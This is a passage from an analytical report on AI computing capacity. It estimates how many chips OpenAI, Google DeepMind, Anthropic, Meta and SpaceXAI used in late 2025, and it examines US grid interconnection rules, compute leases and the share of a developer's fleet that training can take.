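Microsoft also uses chips it does not own. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Google also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026. Amazon (2026) lists Meta and Oracle among the companies that signed new agreements with AWS in the third quarter, but does not say whether the agreements include AI chips.

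### What the five largest developers used

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing, so the amount they own is a poor measure of how much they can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing available to five developers in December 2025, including the computing that serves their users. The last column of the table divides each central estimate by 16 million H100e, the amount running worldwide if chips take one quarter to install.

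| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main source of chips | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rented | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rented | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX | 4% |

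The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the world total. No developer had much more than a tenth of the world total. The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap, so DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI.

The estimate for Anthropic relies partly on a memo to investors from OpenAI, a competitor, which said Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI had an interest in the comparison, and Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing that year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Some of the gap between the two ratios could come from Anthropic's use of cheaper chips, or from capacity that arrived too late in the year to add much to the annual bill.

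Evidence from data centers supports an estimate that Anthropic had around 1 million H100e or more. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, by the end of 2025. A Mississippi site with another 200,000 H100e was probably also for Anthropic, which rented Nvidia chips and TPUs too. Amazon owns the Trainium2 chips, but if they made up half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW, Anthropic was using about 58% of Amazon's installed Trainium2 capacity.

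The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most certain because nearly all of its computing was at two sites near Memphis, and SpaceX has published chip counts and power figures for them. Epoch AI's documentation gives a total of 635,000 H100e, slightly more than the figure in its announcement, but the difference is too small to matter here.

### OpenAI's capacity and its share of the US total

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its total power capacity over several years. That capacity tripled during 2024, from 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW, and had reached 1.9 GW when 2025 closed, though the last figure was an estimate when OpenAI released it. Its computing capacity grew faster than its power capacity because chips improved. It rose from 103,000 H100e to 386,000 and then 1.74 million, an increase of about 17 times in two years.

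OpenAI rounded these figures to the nearest 0.1 GW, which matters most for the early years. The 0.2 GW could have been anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, so power may have grown by between 2.2 and 4.3 times in 2024. The range for 2025 is narrower, at 2.8 to 3.5 times. OpenAI's reported spending suggests that it had more capacity at the end of 2024 than the power figures imply, about 506,000 H100e. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because converting a year's spending into capacity on one date requires more assumptions.

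Nvidia's annual report also suggests that OpenAI was a very large user. Nvidia said that one "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI uses the same phrase to describe itself.

OpenAI's share of American capacity depends on the US share of the world's chips, which the available evidence places somewhere between a half and three-quarters. The following is arithmetic based on Epoch AI's central estimates, and it assumes that all of OpenAI's chips were in the United States:

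- 1.74 million ÷ 16 million = 10.9% of world capacity
- 10.9% ÷ 0.75 = 14.5% of US capacity, if the US had 75% of the world's
- 10.9% ÷ 0.50 = 21.8% of US capacity, if the US had 50%

So OpenAI probably had between 15% and 22% of American AI capacity. Its share would be lower if it used some of its chips abroad, and higher if the whole industry installed chips more slowly. If only 12 million H100e were running worldwide, the range would be 19% to 29%. OpenAI's share would reach the one third in the 2024 estimate only if nearly every uncertain number were in its favour. With a fleet at the top of its interval, 12 million H100e running worldwide and only half of them in the United States, its share would be 36%.

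With a share of 15% to 22%, a run that took 80% of OpenAI's chips would use 12% to 17% of US capacity.

SpaceX has published a more recent figure of 1.0 GW for the end of March 2026. Since May, its own laboratory has been able to use only part of the company's capacity because SpaceX leased one of the Memphis sites to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory had about 1.1 million of SpaceX's 1.4 million H100e available in mid-2026. OpenAI has not published a comparable power figure for 2026, though its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing that year.

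### Inference that cloud companies run

A developer's total could also include the chips that cloud companies use to run that developer's models. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, Azure. Epoch AI estimated that including such chips would raise OpenAI's total by about 25%, and by 50% at most. A 25% increase would bring OpenAI to about 2.2 million H100e, or 14% of world capacity.

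Epoch AI excludes it, partly because of how OpenAI accounts for the business. Until 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of the revenue from these sales and did not pay for the computing. Under an agreement the companies renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI no longer receives any of that revenue.

Anthropic treats similar sales differently. It pays for the computing, records all the revenue, and gives the cloud companies part of the profit, so its 1.19 million H100e probably includes the chips used for these sales. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from the payments to cloud companies, which were reportedly $360 million in 2025. If the cloud companies received half of the gross profit, and gross profit was 40% to 80% of sales, they received 20% to 40% of the revenue, which would put total sales between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI assumes sales of roughly $1 billion, or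 20% to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue. Because Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training, these sales would have used about 10% of its computing.

For a training run, whether the developer can move the chips to other work matters more than the accounting. OpenAI probably cannot order Microsoft to stop serving Azure customers, so the lower total of 1.74 million H100e is the better starting point. Anthropic may have just as little control over the chips that cloud companies use to sell its models, even though it pays for them. Excluding those chips would reduce its total to about 1.07 million H100e.

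## How companies compete for power

A developer can raise its share of the country's AI capacity by opening new data centers or renting existing ones. Chips usually arrive about half a year after a company orders them, but a new electricity supply can take several years. Companies therefore compete hardest for sites that already have power or can get it soon, and the richest company does not always get them.

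### From money to a working data center

A company that wants a large new site on the public grid goes through six steps, some of which can overlap:

1. It secures land near a high-voltage line, often within months, and starts on permits.
2. It asks the local utility for a connection. The request takes little time to file but usually fixes the project's place in a queue.
3. The utility and the regional grid operator study whether existing lines and power stations can serve the site. PJM Interconnection, the operator for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, has proposed a 12-month study that should be twice as fast as its current process, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. That implies about two years today.
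4. The utility builds any new lines and a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Large transformers have commonly taken two years or more to arrive.
5. The company puts up the building, which takes one to two years, or up to three for a very large site.
6. The company orders and installs the chips. Delivery of tens of thousands takes about half a year, and installation adds weeks or months.

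The grid connection study and the substation together take roughly four years if the utility waits for the study before it orders equipment. The building and the chips take two or three years, and the company can work on them while it waits for the connection. So in 2026 the grid connection probably determines when most large grid-supplied sites open. The times for buildings and chip deliveries come from an Epoch AI analysis of how lead times grow with scale.

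Some companies have built much faster than others. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days by moving into an existing factory and running gas turbines while it waited for grid power. Crusoe, a data center builder, aimed to have 1.2 GW at its campus in Abilene, Texas, two years after construction began. Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 GW, was on course to take four to five years.

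### Ways to get power sooner

The alternatives to waiting for an ordinary connection differ in cost and speed:

| Route | Cost | Time to power | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grid connection | Connection equipment and, increasingly, grid upgrades | About four years | Most large sites |
| Gas generators on site | About $2 million per MW for heavy-duty machines, before fuel | Two to three years for a large plant, less for small turbines and engines | xAI, Anthropic |
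| Contract with a neighbouring power plant | Private price, with savings on grid charges | When the building is ready, if regulators agree | Amazon |
| Lease of a running site | $15 billion a year in Anthropic's deal with SpaceX | About a month | Anthropic, Microsoft |
| Connection with cuts at peak hours | Idle chips or backup power during cuts | Before the utility finishes its upgrades | Mostly still proposals |

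Gas generators cost little compared with the chips they power. Anthropic has committed $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of heavy-duty machines, according to a Financial Times figure cited in *How AI is powered* (2026), by the advocacy group Better Data Center Project. That is $2 million per megawatt. Epoch AI put the hardware for the second phase of Colossus at nearly $10 billion, when the site drew about 300 MW, or roughly $33 million per megawatt. On these rough figures, generators add about 6% to the hardware cost, excluding fuel and installation.

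Better Data Center Project estimates that Anthropic will get about 2.5 GW, a quarter of the power at its contracted sites, from gas burned on site. Simple-cycle turbines and engines make up 80% of that capacity. They burn more fuel per unit of electricity than modern combined-cycle plants but take less time to install, so the buyers seem to care more about speed than fuel bills. The group also counts 177 GW of planned on-site gas capacity nationwide, more than four times the rated capacity of all US data centers in 2024. Many of these plants will probably never be built.

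A company can avoid building a new power plant by contracting with an existing one. By 2024 Amazon owned a campus beside a 2.5 GW nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and had a contract for up to 960 MW of its output. Epoch AI wrote that year that companies sign such deals mainly to save on grid connection costs and to secure a reliable supply. Two utilities sought to hold Amazon to the 300 MW it was already buying, arguing that the arrangement let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs. In November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power transmission, rejected an agreement that would have let the campus draw more power directly from the plant. Amazon later arranged to take the power through the grid instead.

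Few plants could support a deal of this size. Epoch AI found at least 27 US power plants larger than 2.5 GW, and long-term contracts probably already cover much of their output. Regulators are also restricting these deals. PJM has proposed letting a customer subtract at most 50 MW of on-site generation from its grid use, with exemptions for some older contracts. Since March 2026, Texas has required state approval before a large new user can pair with a generator registered before September 2025.

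Renting from a specialist AI cloud such as CoreWeave, or from a rival with spare chips, is the fastest route because the landlord has already completed all six steps. A lease shifts capacity from the landlord's share to the tenant's without adding to the country's total.

A data center that can stop when the grid is short of power can sometimes connect before the utility finishes its upgrades. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes three services that PJM has proposed on these terms. Customers would have to show that they can reduce their use within five minutes of an instruction. PJM would suspend a customer for 120 days after one failure and end the service after a second. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, offers a similar interim service for up to seven years. It has also proposed a service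 that cuts customers' power to zero whenever the local price exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour, a much lower trigger than other operators have suggested.

These terms suit inference better than training, because inference can move to another site during a power cut, while a training cluster sits idle unless the site has its own backup power. A developer with several data centers might therefore accept cuts at the sites that serve users and keep its firm connections for training.

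### Why the highest bidder does not simply win

A utility cannot auction its next available gigawatt, and a developer does not move up the queue by offering twice the usual price. State regulators control the utility's retail rates, FERC approves transmission rates, and the law bars utilities from favouring one customer over a similar one without good reason.

Queues instead favor companies that ask early, and a request costs little compared with the value of a place near the front. Developers apply before they have customers or financing, sometimes in several places for the same project. By summer 2026, large users had asked to connect 474 GW to the main Texas grid, and data centers made up about 90% of that. The grid's record demand, set on July 22, was 91 GW. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

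In September the grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), sorted the requests for its first group study, as National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports:

| ERCOT's decision | Projects | Requested power |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier, conditionally | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Second tier, for further study | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Left out of the first group study | 373 | 302.2 GW |

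Only 13% of the requested power reached the top tier, but that would still equal nearly three-quarters of the state's record demand. The rows total about 497 GW, so the list had changed since the summer count.

Speculative requests also slow genuine ones, because planners spend time on both and may plan lines for demand that never appears. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, applies to users of 75 MW or more. According to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, applicants must control their site and make financial commitments before ERCOT will study a project. They must also disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas, but not in other states.

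Some utilities now make it expensive to reserve power and not use it. Since 2025, AEP Ohio has charged large new data centers for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. In November 2026, staff at the Texas utility commission proposed a standard contract that would base a minimum bill on the customer's reserved peak and charge the customer the full cost of its connection equipment.

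SPP has proposed capping what other customers pay toward upgrades at $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million in total, whichever is lower. The $25 million limit would apply to any request above 50 MW, and for a 1 GW campus the cap works out to $25,000 per megawatt. The developer would pay the rest over up to 40 years and have to post financial security.

Rules like these make money matter more in the competition for power. Google can guarantee payments on a gigawatt for a decade, which a speculator with an option on farmland cannot easily do.

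### The rules in late 2026

Federal rules for connecting large electricity users were still unsettled in December 2026. FERC took up the issue in October 2025 at the direction of the Department of Energy. On June 18, 2026, it ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or change their rules for connecting data centers and other large users. The orders changed no tariffs (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). FERC took no action outside the six regions, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026), so areas such as most of the Southeast were unaffected.

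FERC wanted clearer studies, flexible services, rules for data centers beside power plants, and protection for other customers from upgrade costs. The operators' answers, most of which arrived in mid-November, differ considerably. New England's operator would require customers who want firm service to bring new power supply, California's would leave local utilities in the lead, and PJM would study new generators and new large users together.

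PJM asked FERC to rule within 120 days, but it expects that the first application window under its faster process won't open until late November 2027. With a 12-month study, the first results would come around the end of 2028. Until then, large projects in the region depend on the slower process.

PJM is also short of generation. In 2025, it forecast that peak demand would rise by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of the increase. Howland (2026) reports in *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* that PJM failed to buy enough capacity to meet its reserve target in its last two main auctions. It planned to buy another 6.8 GW starting September 30, but put the purchase on hold after FERC questioned who would pay.

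PJM had also wanted to cut off large new users first in a shortage if they had not arranged matching generation. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC rejected this rule in October because it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory. The states may still write such rules. The decision removed one reason for a developer to build its own power supply, but it left open how often a new data center might lose power.

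Texas went further on August 3, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection and told regulators to approve no more until it was finished. ERCOT stopped approving power for new data centers of 75 MW or more. It also postponed Batch Zero, the group study that would have determined how much power each project could have, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that data centers with their own power supply or outside ERCOT's territory were exempt.

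Despite the exemption for on-site power, a site with its own gas turbines could still be held up, because on September 21 Abbott also halted the environmental permits that data centers need, including those for air pollution. That second pause ended in mid-November, but at the end of the month there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the first.

ERCOT planned to complete the audit by December 10, and the state's utility commission planned to discuss it on December 17. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that only six of more than 400 projects had agreed by December 3 to publish their answers, so the audit will not add much public detail about individual sites. Gina Hinojosa, who won the November election for governor, has promised a moratorium on data centers when she takes office. New York began its own year-long halt in July.

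Pauses like these don't affect data centers that already have power, so they tend to preserve the existing division of capacity. A developer that planned to catch up by building in Texas has to wait, build elsewhere, or rent from a company that connected earlier.

### Contracts in place of data centers

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few data centers, so they compete for power through the companies that build them. They promise years in advance to pay for capacity, and the builders use those promises to raise money. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Some of its power contracts run for 20 years.

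The main announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic, shown below, are large. OpenAI made its announcements between July and October 2025. The first four for Anthropic are from the list in The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*.

| Developer | Supplier | Announced size |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | Up to 5 GW |
| Anthropic | Google and Broadcom | 5 GW |
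| Anthropic | Microsoft and Nvidia | $30 billion of Azure capacity |
| Anthropic | Fluidstack | $50 billion |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | More than 300 MW at Colossus 1, plus part of Colossus 2 |
| OpenAI | Oracle | 4.5 GW |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | At least 10 GW, in a letter of intent |
| OpenAI | AMD | 6 GW |
| OpenAI | Broadcom | 10 GW |

Adding OpenAI's four deals together could count the same power twice, because Oracle provides data centers, while Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom provide chips that have to go into somebody's data center. The three chip deals were not due to start delivering until the second half of 2026. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, less than a fifth of the Broadcom deal alone.

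Anthropic had contracts for 15 GW by October 2026, including 5.9 to 9.6 GW for specific sites, according to Better Data Center Project. Its capacity at the end of 2025 was about 1.4 GW, if a memo by its rival OpenAI was right. Adding Colossus 1 brings that to 1.7 GW, or 11% of the contracted total. Anthropic's capacity in late 2026 must have been higher because other suppliers also added capacity during the year, but the company gave no gigawatt figures in its IPO prospectus.

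The dollar figures in Anthropic's prospectus measure different things. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, relaying a Fortune report, gives $417 billion of agreements plus $125 billion to $150 billion reserved for 2028 to 2031. An amended version from November lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of that falls before the end of 2030, so the total is a poor guide to how much power Anthropic will have this decade.

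Anthropic is also moving closer to building its own data centers. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, other companies will provide the land, power and day-to-day operation, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment inside. This reduces its dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell AI models of their own.

### The Colossus lease

Companies that buy capacity through long contracts are slow to adjust to unexpected demand. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and it had planned for roughly tenfold growth in 2026. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* reports that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the company was on course for 80-fold growth by May. Customers were running into usage limits and outages, and a new data center would have come far too late to help.

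That month Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, xAI's owner. The site had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 MW of power, and Anthropic expected to be using it within a month. The companies soon extended the deal to part of Colossus 2. According to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees at the start, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Further agreements up to October brought the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029.

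The price suggests that finished capacity was scarce. At the 2025 prices implied by OpenAI's cloud bill, Anthropic's $15 billion a year would rent about 1.5 million H100e, more than SpaceX's entire fleet of 1.4 million in mid-2026. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Anthropic had only about 300,000 of those 1.4 million. Either Anthropic was paying several times the 2025 rate, or the contract covered a large part of Colossus 2 that was not yet running.

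SpaceX had its own reasons to rent out Colossus 1. The site combines several types of chip, which makes it awkward for a single large training run, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that SpaceX also had delays passing data between Colossus 1 and its other data centers. SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a large paying customer was welcome.

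Anthropic wanted the capacity mainly for inference, which can run on mixed chips. But the lease could also help its training, because each request served on Colossus frees capacity elsewhere. The 90-day clause keeps Anthropic's firm commitment at any time to about $3.75 billion, but it also limits how far Anthropic can rely on the capacity, because SpaceX could take it back partway through a long training run.

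### Whether power, chips or money runs out first

In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to limit the largest training runs before chip production did. It estimated that the largest run in 2030 could use between 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^30 calculations given the available power, and between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 given the chip supply. The power limit was tighter by a factor of five at the low end and 2.5 at the high end.

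Much of what has happened since supports that order in the United States. Texas stopped connecting large data centers, and PJM could not buy enough generating capacity. Companies chose inefficient gas turbines because they were available sooner, which would make little sense if the chips were going to be late anyway. The Colossus lease is weaker evidence because Anthropic rented chips, buildings and power together, so the deal shows a shortage of finished data centers but not which part was missing.

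The argument that chips are a tighter limit than power is that a power shortage is easier to get around. A developer short of power can buy its own generators for a small fraction of what it spends on hardware, but it has no comparable way around a chip shortage. Epoch AI's 2024 study identified two bottlenecks in chip production: advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Expanding an existing chip factory takes about two years, and building a new one takes four to five. In a later analysis of lead times, Epoch AI expects new factories to become necessary once a single laboratory's computing investment reaches around $300 billion.

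Chips in storage would suggest that companies are short of power, and empty powered halls would suggest that they are short of chips, but nobody publishes figures for either. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave was installing new chips within weeks of their arrival, so its buildings were apparently ready. That could mean chips were its limit, or that it ordered them to match its buildings.

A third view is that funding will become the limit first. In the same analysis, Epoch AI argued that investors would expand in stages, waiting for returns from each before paying for the next. Each tenfold increase in scale would lengthen lead times by about a year, so investors would also wait longer for evidence. On that basis, a trillion-dollar cluster expected around 2030 based on the trend would arrive around 2035.

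So far, spending has sped up instead. In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing spending was growing about 2.2 times a year, but the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend in 2026 was about three times its reported cloud bill for 2025. Investors have also let developers commit to spending far more than their current income. Anthropic's five largest compute deals by stated amount would cost about $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

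These commitments postpone the financial limit and could make it more abrupt when it comes. Reuters reported that Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of an earlier $518 billion total whether or not it used the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, however, can leave at any time. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, the builders who borrow against its commitments would find it harder to finance the next site.

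Power is probably the tightest of the three limits in the United States for a developer that wants more capacity within a year or two. Even a very rich company cannot get a new gigawatt from the grid in that time, so it has to generate the power itself or rent from someone who already has it. For capacity due near 2030, there is still time to build power stations, so chip production and investors' patience may matter more.

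## Front-loading: new capacity goes to training first

A developer that front-loads gives most of its fleet to training when a large run starts and moves that capacity to inference when the run ends. Alternatively, it could use a large new site immediately to serve users with its existing models. The 2024 estimate assumes that developers front-load. Otherwise, the leading company could not put anything close to 80% of its capacity into one run.

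A developer that front-loads may use half of its computing for training over the year but do most of that training in the months of a single run, which can then take more than half of the fleet. Under a fixed split, in which training gets the same half of the fleet all year, no run can take more than half. Annual accounts therefore don't show a developer's peak share, the fraction of the fleet that one run occupies while it is under way.

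Ordering capacity early is different from front-loading, because it affects when chips arrive rather than how they are used. A cloud company may order chips two years ahead and rent out each one the day it starts working. A developer may lease a site only a month before using it and still put training first.

### Where the 80% comes from

Epoch AI wrote that the fraction was difficult to know, so it based its 80% figure on what it called a simple heuristic argument with two premises: developers use about as much computing to run their models as to train them, and the computing they use for training grows fourfold a year.

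Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of computing to train its 2029 models. In 2030 it uses 1 unit to run those models for users and 4 units to train its next models, so training takes 4 of the 5 units it uses that year, or 80%.

The notes to the estimate give one quarter of the 2030 total to inference and three quarters to training, but then put training's share at 80%. Three quarters is right if the developer has 4 units in total in 2030, with 1 for inference and 3 for training. But then training has only tripled, which contradicts the premise of fourfold growth. The 80% figure requires 4 units for training plus 1 for inference. The choice hardly affects the final estimate, since 33% × 75% is 25% and 33% × 80% is 26%.

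The year's delay between training a model and running it matters much more. If users ran each model in the year the developer trained it, and running it took as much computing as training it, training would get 50% every year however fast it grew. Training gets 80% because users run each model a year later, when the computing used for training has already quadrupled.

The same reasoning works for other growth rates:

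*training's share of the fleet = g ÷ (g + r)*

Here *g* is this year's training compute divided by last year's, and *r* is the compute existing models need for inference this year, also divided by last year's training compute. Epoch AI's premises amount to *g* = 4 and *r* = 1.

| Yearly growth in training (*g*) | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 67% | 50% | 33% |
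| 2 | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | 86% | 75% | 60% |
| 4 | 89% | 80% | 67% |
| 5 | 91% | 83% | 71% |

So front-loading on this scale depends on rapid growth. A developer whose training compute stays flat has to keep half its fleet for users when *r* = 1, and more if its models are popular.

The computing used for the largest training runs has grown fast on average but unevenly. Epoch AI estimated that it grew by a factor of four to five each year and expected this to continue. Yet OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so *g* was below 1 for that step. Epoch AI attributes the drop partly to competition, which left OpenAI little time, and to the amount of testing needed to scale up the later stages of training.

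Some of the growth also came from longer runs, which need no extra chips. Training runs lengthened by 26% to 50% a year. Dividing this out of the four- to fivefold annual growth leaves growth of 2.7 to 4 times a year in the chips in use at any one moment. With *r* = 1, the peak share is then 73% to 80%.

If a developer trains on its new chips and serves users on its old ones, training takes a smaller share of the fleet's power than of its computing speed, because new chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in computing speed each year in 2024 and 2025, but only tripled in power. At those rates, training that uses four times as much computing speed as inference draws only about three times as much power. Training then takes 80% of the fleet's computing speed but about 75% of its power.

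A developer can also grow its training compute faster than its fleet for a while by giving training a larger fraction of its chips. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that developers could keep raising training compute fivefold a year this way for another year or two. If training takes 40% of a fleet that triples each year, fivefold growth raises its share to 67% after one year and would require 111% after two, which is impossible.

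### One developer's year

A hypothetical developer has a 1 GW site that serves users with last year's model. On January 1 it opens a new 4 GW site. The country has 20 GW of AI capacity in total.

The developer starts a training run on the whole new site. The run uses 80% of the developer's fleet and 20% of the country's capacity. It lasts six months, within the two to nine months that Epoch AI assumed for large runs. Meanwhile, new users keep arriving but the old site cannot serve any more, so the developer limits how much each customer can use or moves some customers to a smaller model.

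The run ends at the end of June, and the developer releases the new model in July. At first the developer needs only 1 GW of the new site to serve users and uses the other 3 GW for experiments. As customers adopt the model, the developer moves another gigawatt to inference each month.

| Month | Training run | Experiments | Inference | Run's share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 4 GW | 0 | 1 GW | 80% |
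| July | 0 | 3 GW | 2 GW | 0% |
| August | 0 | 2 GW | 3 GW | 0% |
| September | 0 | 1 GW | 4 GW | 0% |
| October to December | 0 | 0 | 5 GW | 0% |

Over the year, the run uses 24 gigawatt-months, experiments use 6 and inference uses 30. Half of the computing therefore goes to users and half to research and training, the same as under a fixed 50% split. The run's share averages 40% over the year, half of its peak.

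Giving another run 80% of the fleet the next January is harder, because users now fill all 5 GW. To do it without taking capacity from them, the developer would have to open a 20 GW site, as much as the whole country had a year earlier. If it opens 5 GW, the run gets 50%. If it opens nothing, all the capacity for training has to be taken from paying customers. When users keep the existing capacity busy, the peak share is the new capacity divided by the developer's total.

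OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW during 2025, so the additions made up 68% of its power at the end of the year, or 78% of its computing speed. OpenAI could have given at most these shares to one training run without using the capacity it had a year earlier, and could have reached them only if all the new capacity had been ready on the same day.

### Sites that open in stages

Large sites usually open one building at a time. If OpenAI's power grew at a steady rate through 2025, it had about 1.07 GW in the middle of the year, of which 0.47 GW had opened since January. A run that started in July on all of that new capacity would have taken 44% of the fleet. To use a larger share, OpenAI would have had to hold finished buildings empty until the others were ready, or give them temporary work and clear it out when the run began.

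Capacity at the Memphis sites has arrived in blocks of 100,000 chips or more. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 chips in September 2024 and added another 100,000 by about February 2025. Colossus 2 started with 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips around October 2025 and added 110,000 newer chips by April 2026. The first Colossus 2 block came to 278,000 H100e, or 44% of the 635,000 that the documentation gives for the company at the end of 2025. A training run confined to that block, then the company's newest, would have had a little over half of the 80% share of company capacity that the estimate assumes.

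Phased building lets a developer start training on the first block before the last is finished. The developer can also add blocks to a run already under way, or link two sites, if the network between them is good enough.

### Whether inference really matches training

The premise of equal spending comes from Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, which starts from a rough comparison. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company's models were producing about 100 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Developers trained models of the time on something like 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference. Training therefore took as much compute as 30 trillion tokens of inference, which seemed oddly close to the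 36 trillion produced in a year.

Developers can trade training compute for inference compute, and vice versa. They can train a small model for longer than usual, so that it matches a bigger model but takes less compute to run. They can also use less compute for training and have the model try each problem several times. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) surveyed such techniques and found that, as a rule of thumb, each could cut compute on one side about tenfold while raising it somewhat more than tenfold on the other.

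Suppose a developer spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference. If it trains with ten times as much computing, it needs only a tenth of the inference for the same results, so its total spending falls from 101 units to 20. A developer that spends far more on training than on inference would save by training less. Total spending is lowest when training and inference spending are equal.

The tradeoff between training and inference compute may not be exactly one for one. If cutting inference compute by *α* powers of ten requires increasing training compute by *β* powers of ten, total compute is lowest when training gets a fraction *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*) of it. For example, if a tenfold increase in training compute cuts inference compute a hundredfold, training should get two thirds of the total. Training or inference would get ten times as much compute as the other only if *α* were about ten times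 *β* or a tenth of it, and Epoch AI found no evidence of a ratio that extreme.

The balance may favor training slightly more. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites research, including the survey by Villalobos and Atkinson, suggesting that ten times more inference on a task often improves results as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training (the main stage of training, on a large body of data). By the formula above, training should then get between half and two thirds of the total, so *r* is between 0.5 and 1. With fourfold growth, training gets 80% to 89% of the fleet.

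The argument's weak point is that developers have to guess demand before they train. If a model turns out to be far more popular than expected, the developer can't go back and train it differently, and inference takes as much capacity as customers demand. With fourfold growth and three times the expected inference, training's share falls from 80% to 57%. The trade also stops working once a developer has used every known way of reducing the compute a model needs to run, because extra demand then simply adds to inference. Epoch AI considered this the most likely way for its conclusion to be wrong.

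OpenAI's spending fits an equal split between research and training on one side and inference on the other quite well, but it doesn't follow the pattern that the 80% figure requires. According to news reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing spending in 2024 included $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, which it amortized over several years. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research and training and about the same on inference.

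Spending on research and training therefore roughly doubled, from $4 billion to $8 billion, so *g* was about 2. Inference in 2025 cost about twice what research and training had cost the year before, so *r* was also about 2, and the formula gives 50%. (Falling computing prices would raise *g* and *r* by the same factor and leave the result unchanged.) The derivation of 80% assumes that inference matches the previous year's training, but here it matched the same year's. Demand grew fast enough to eliminate the delay that makes front-loading possible.

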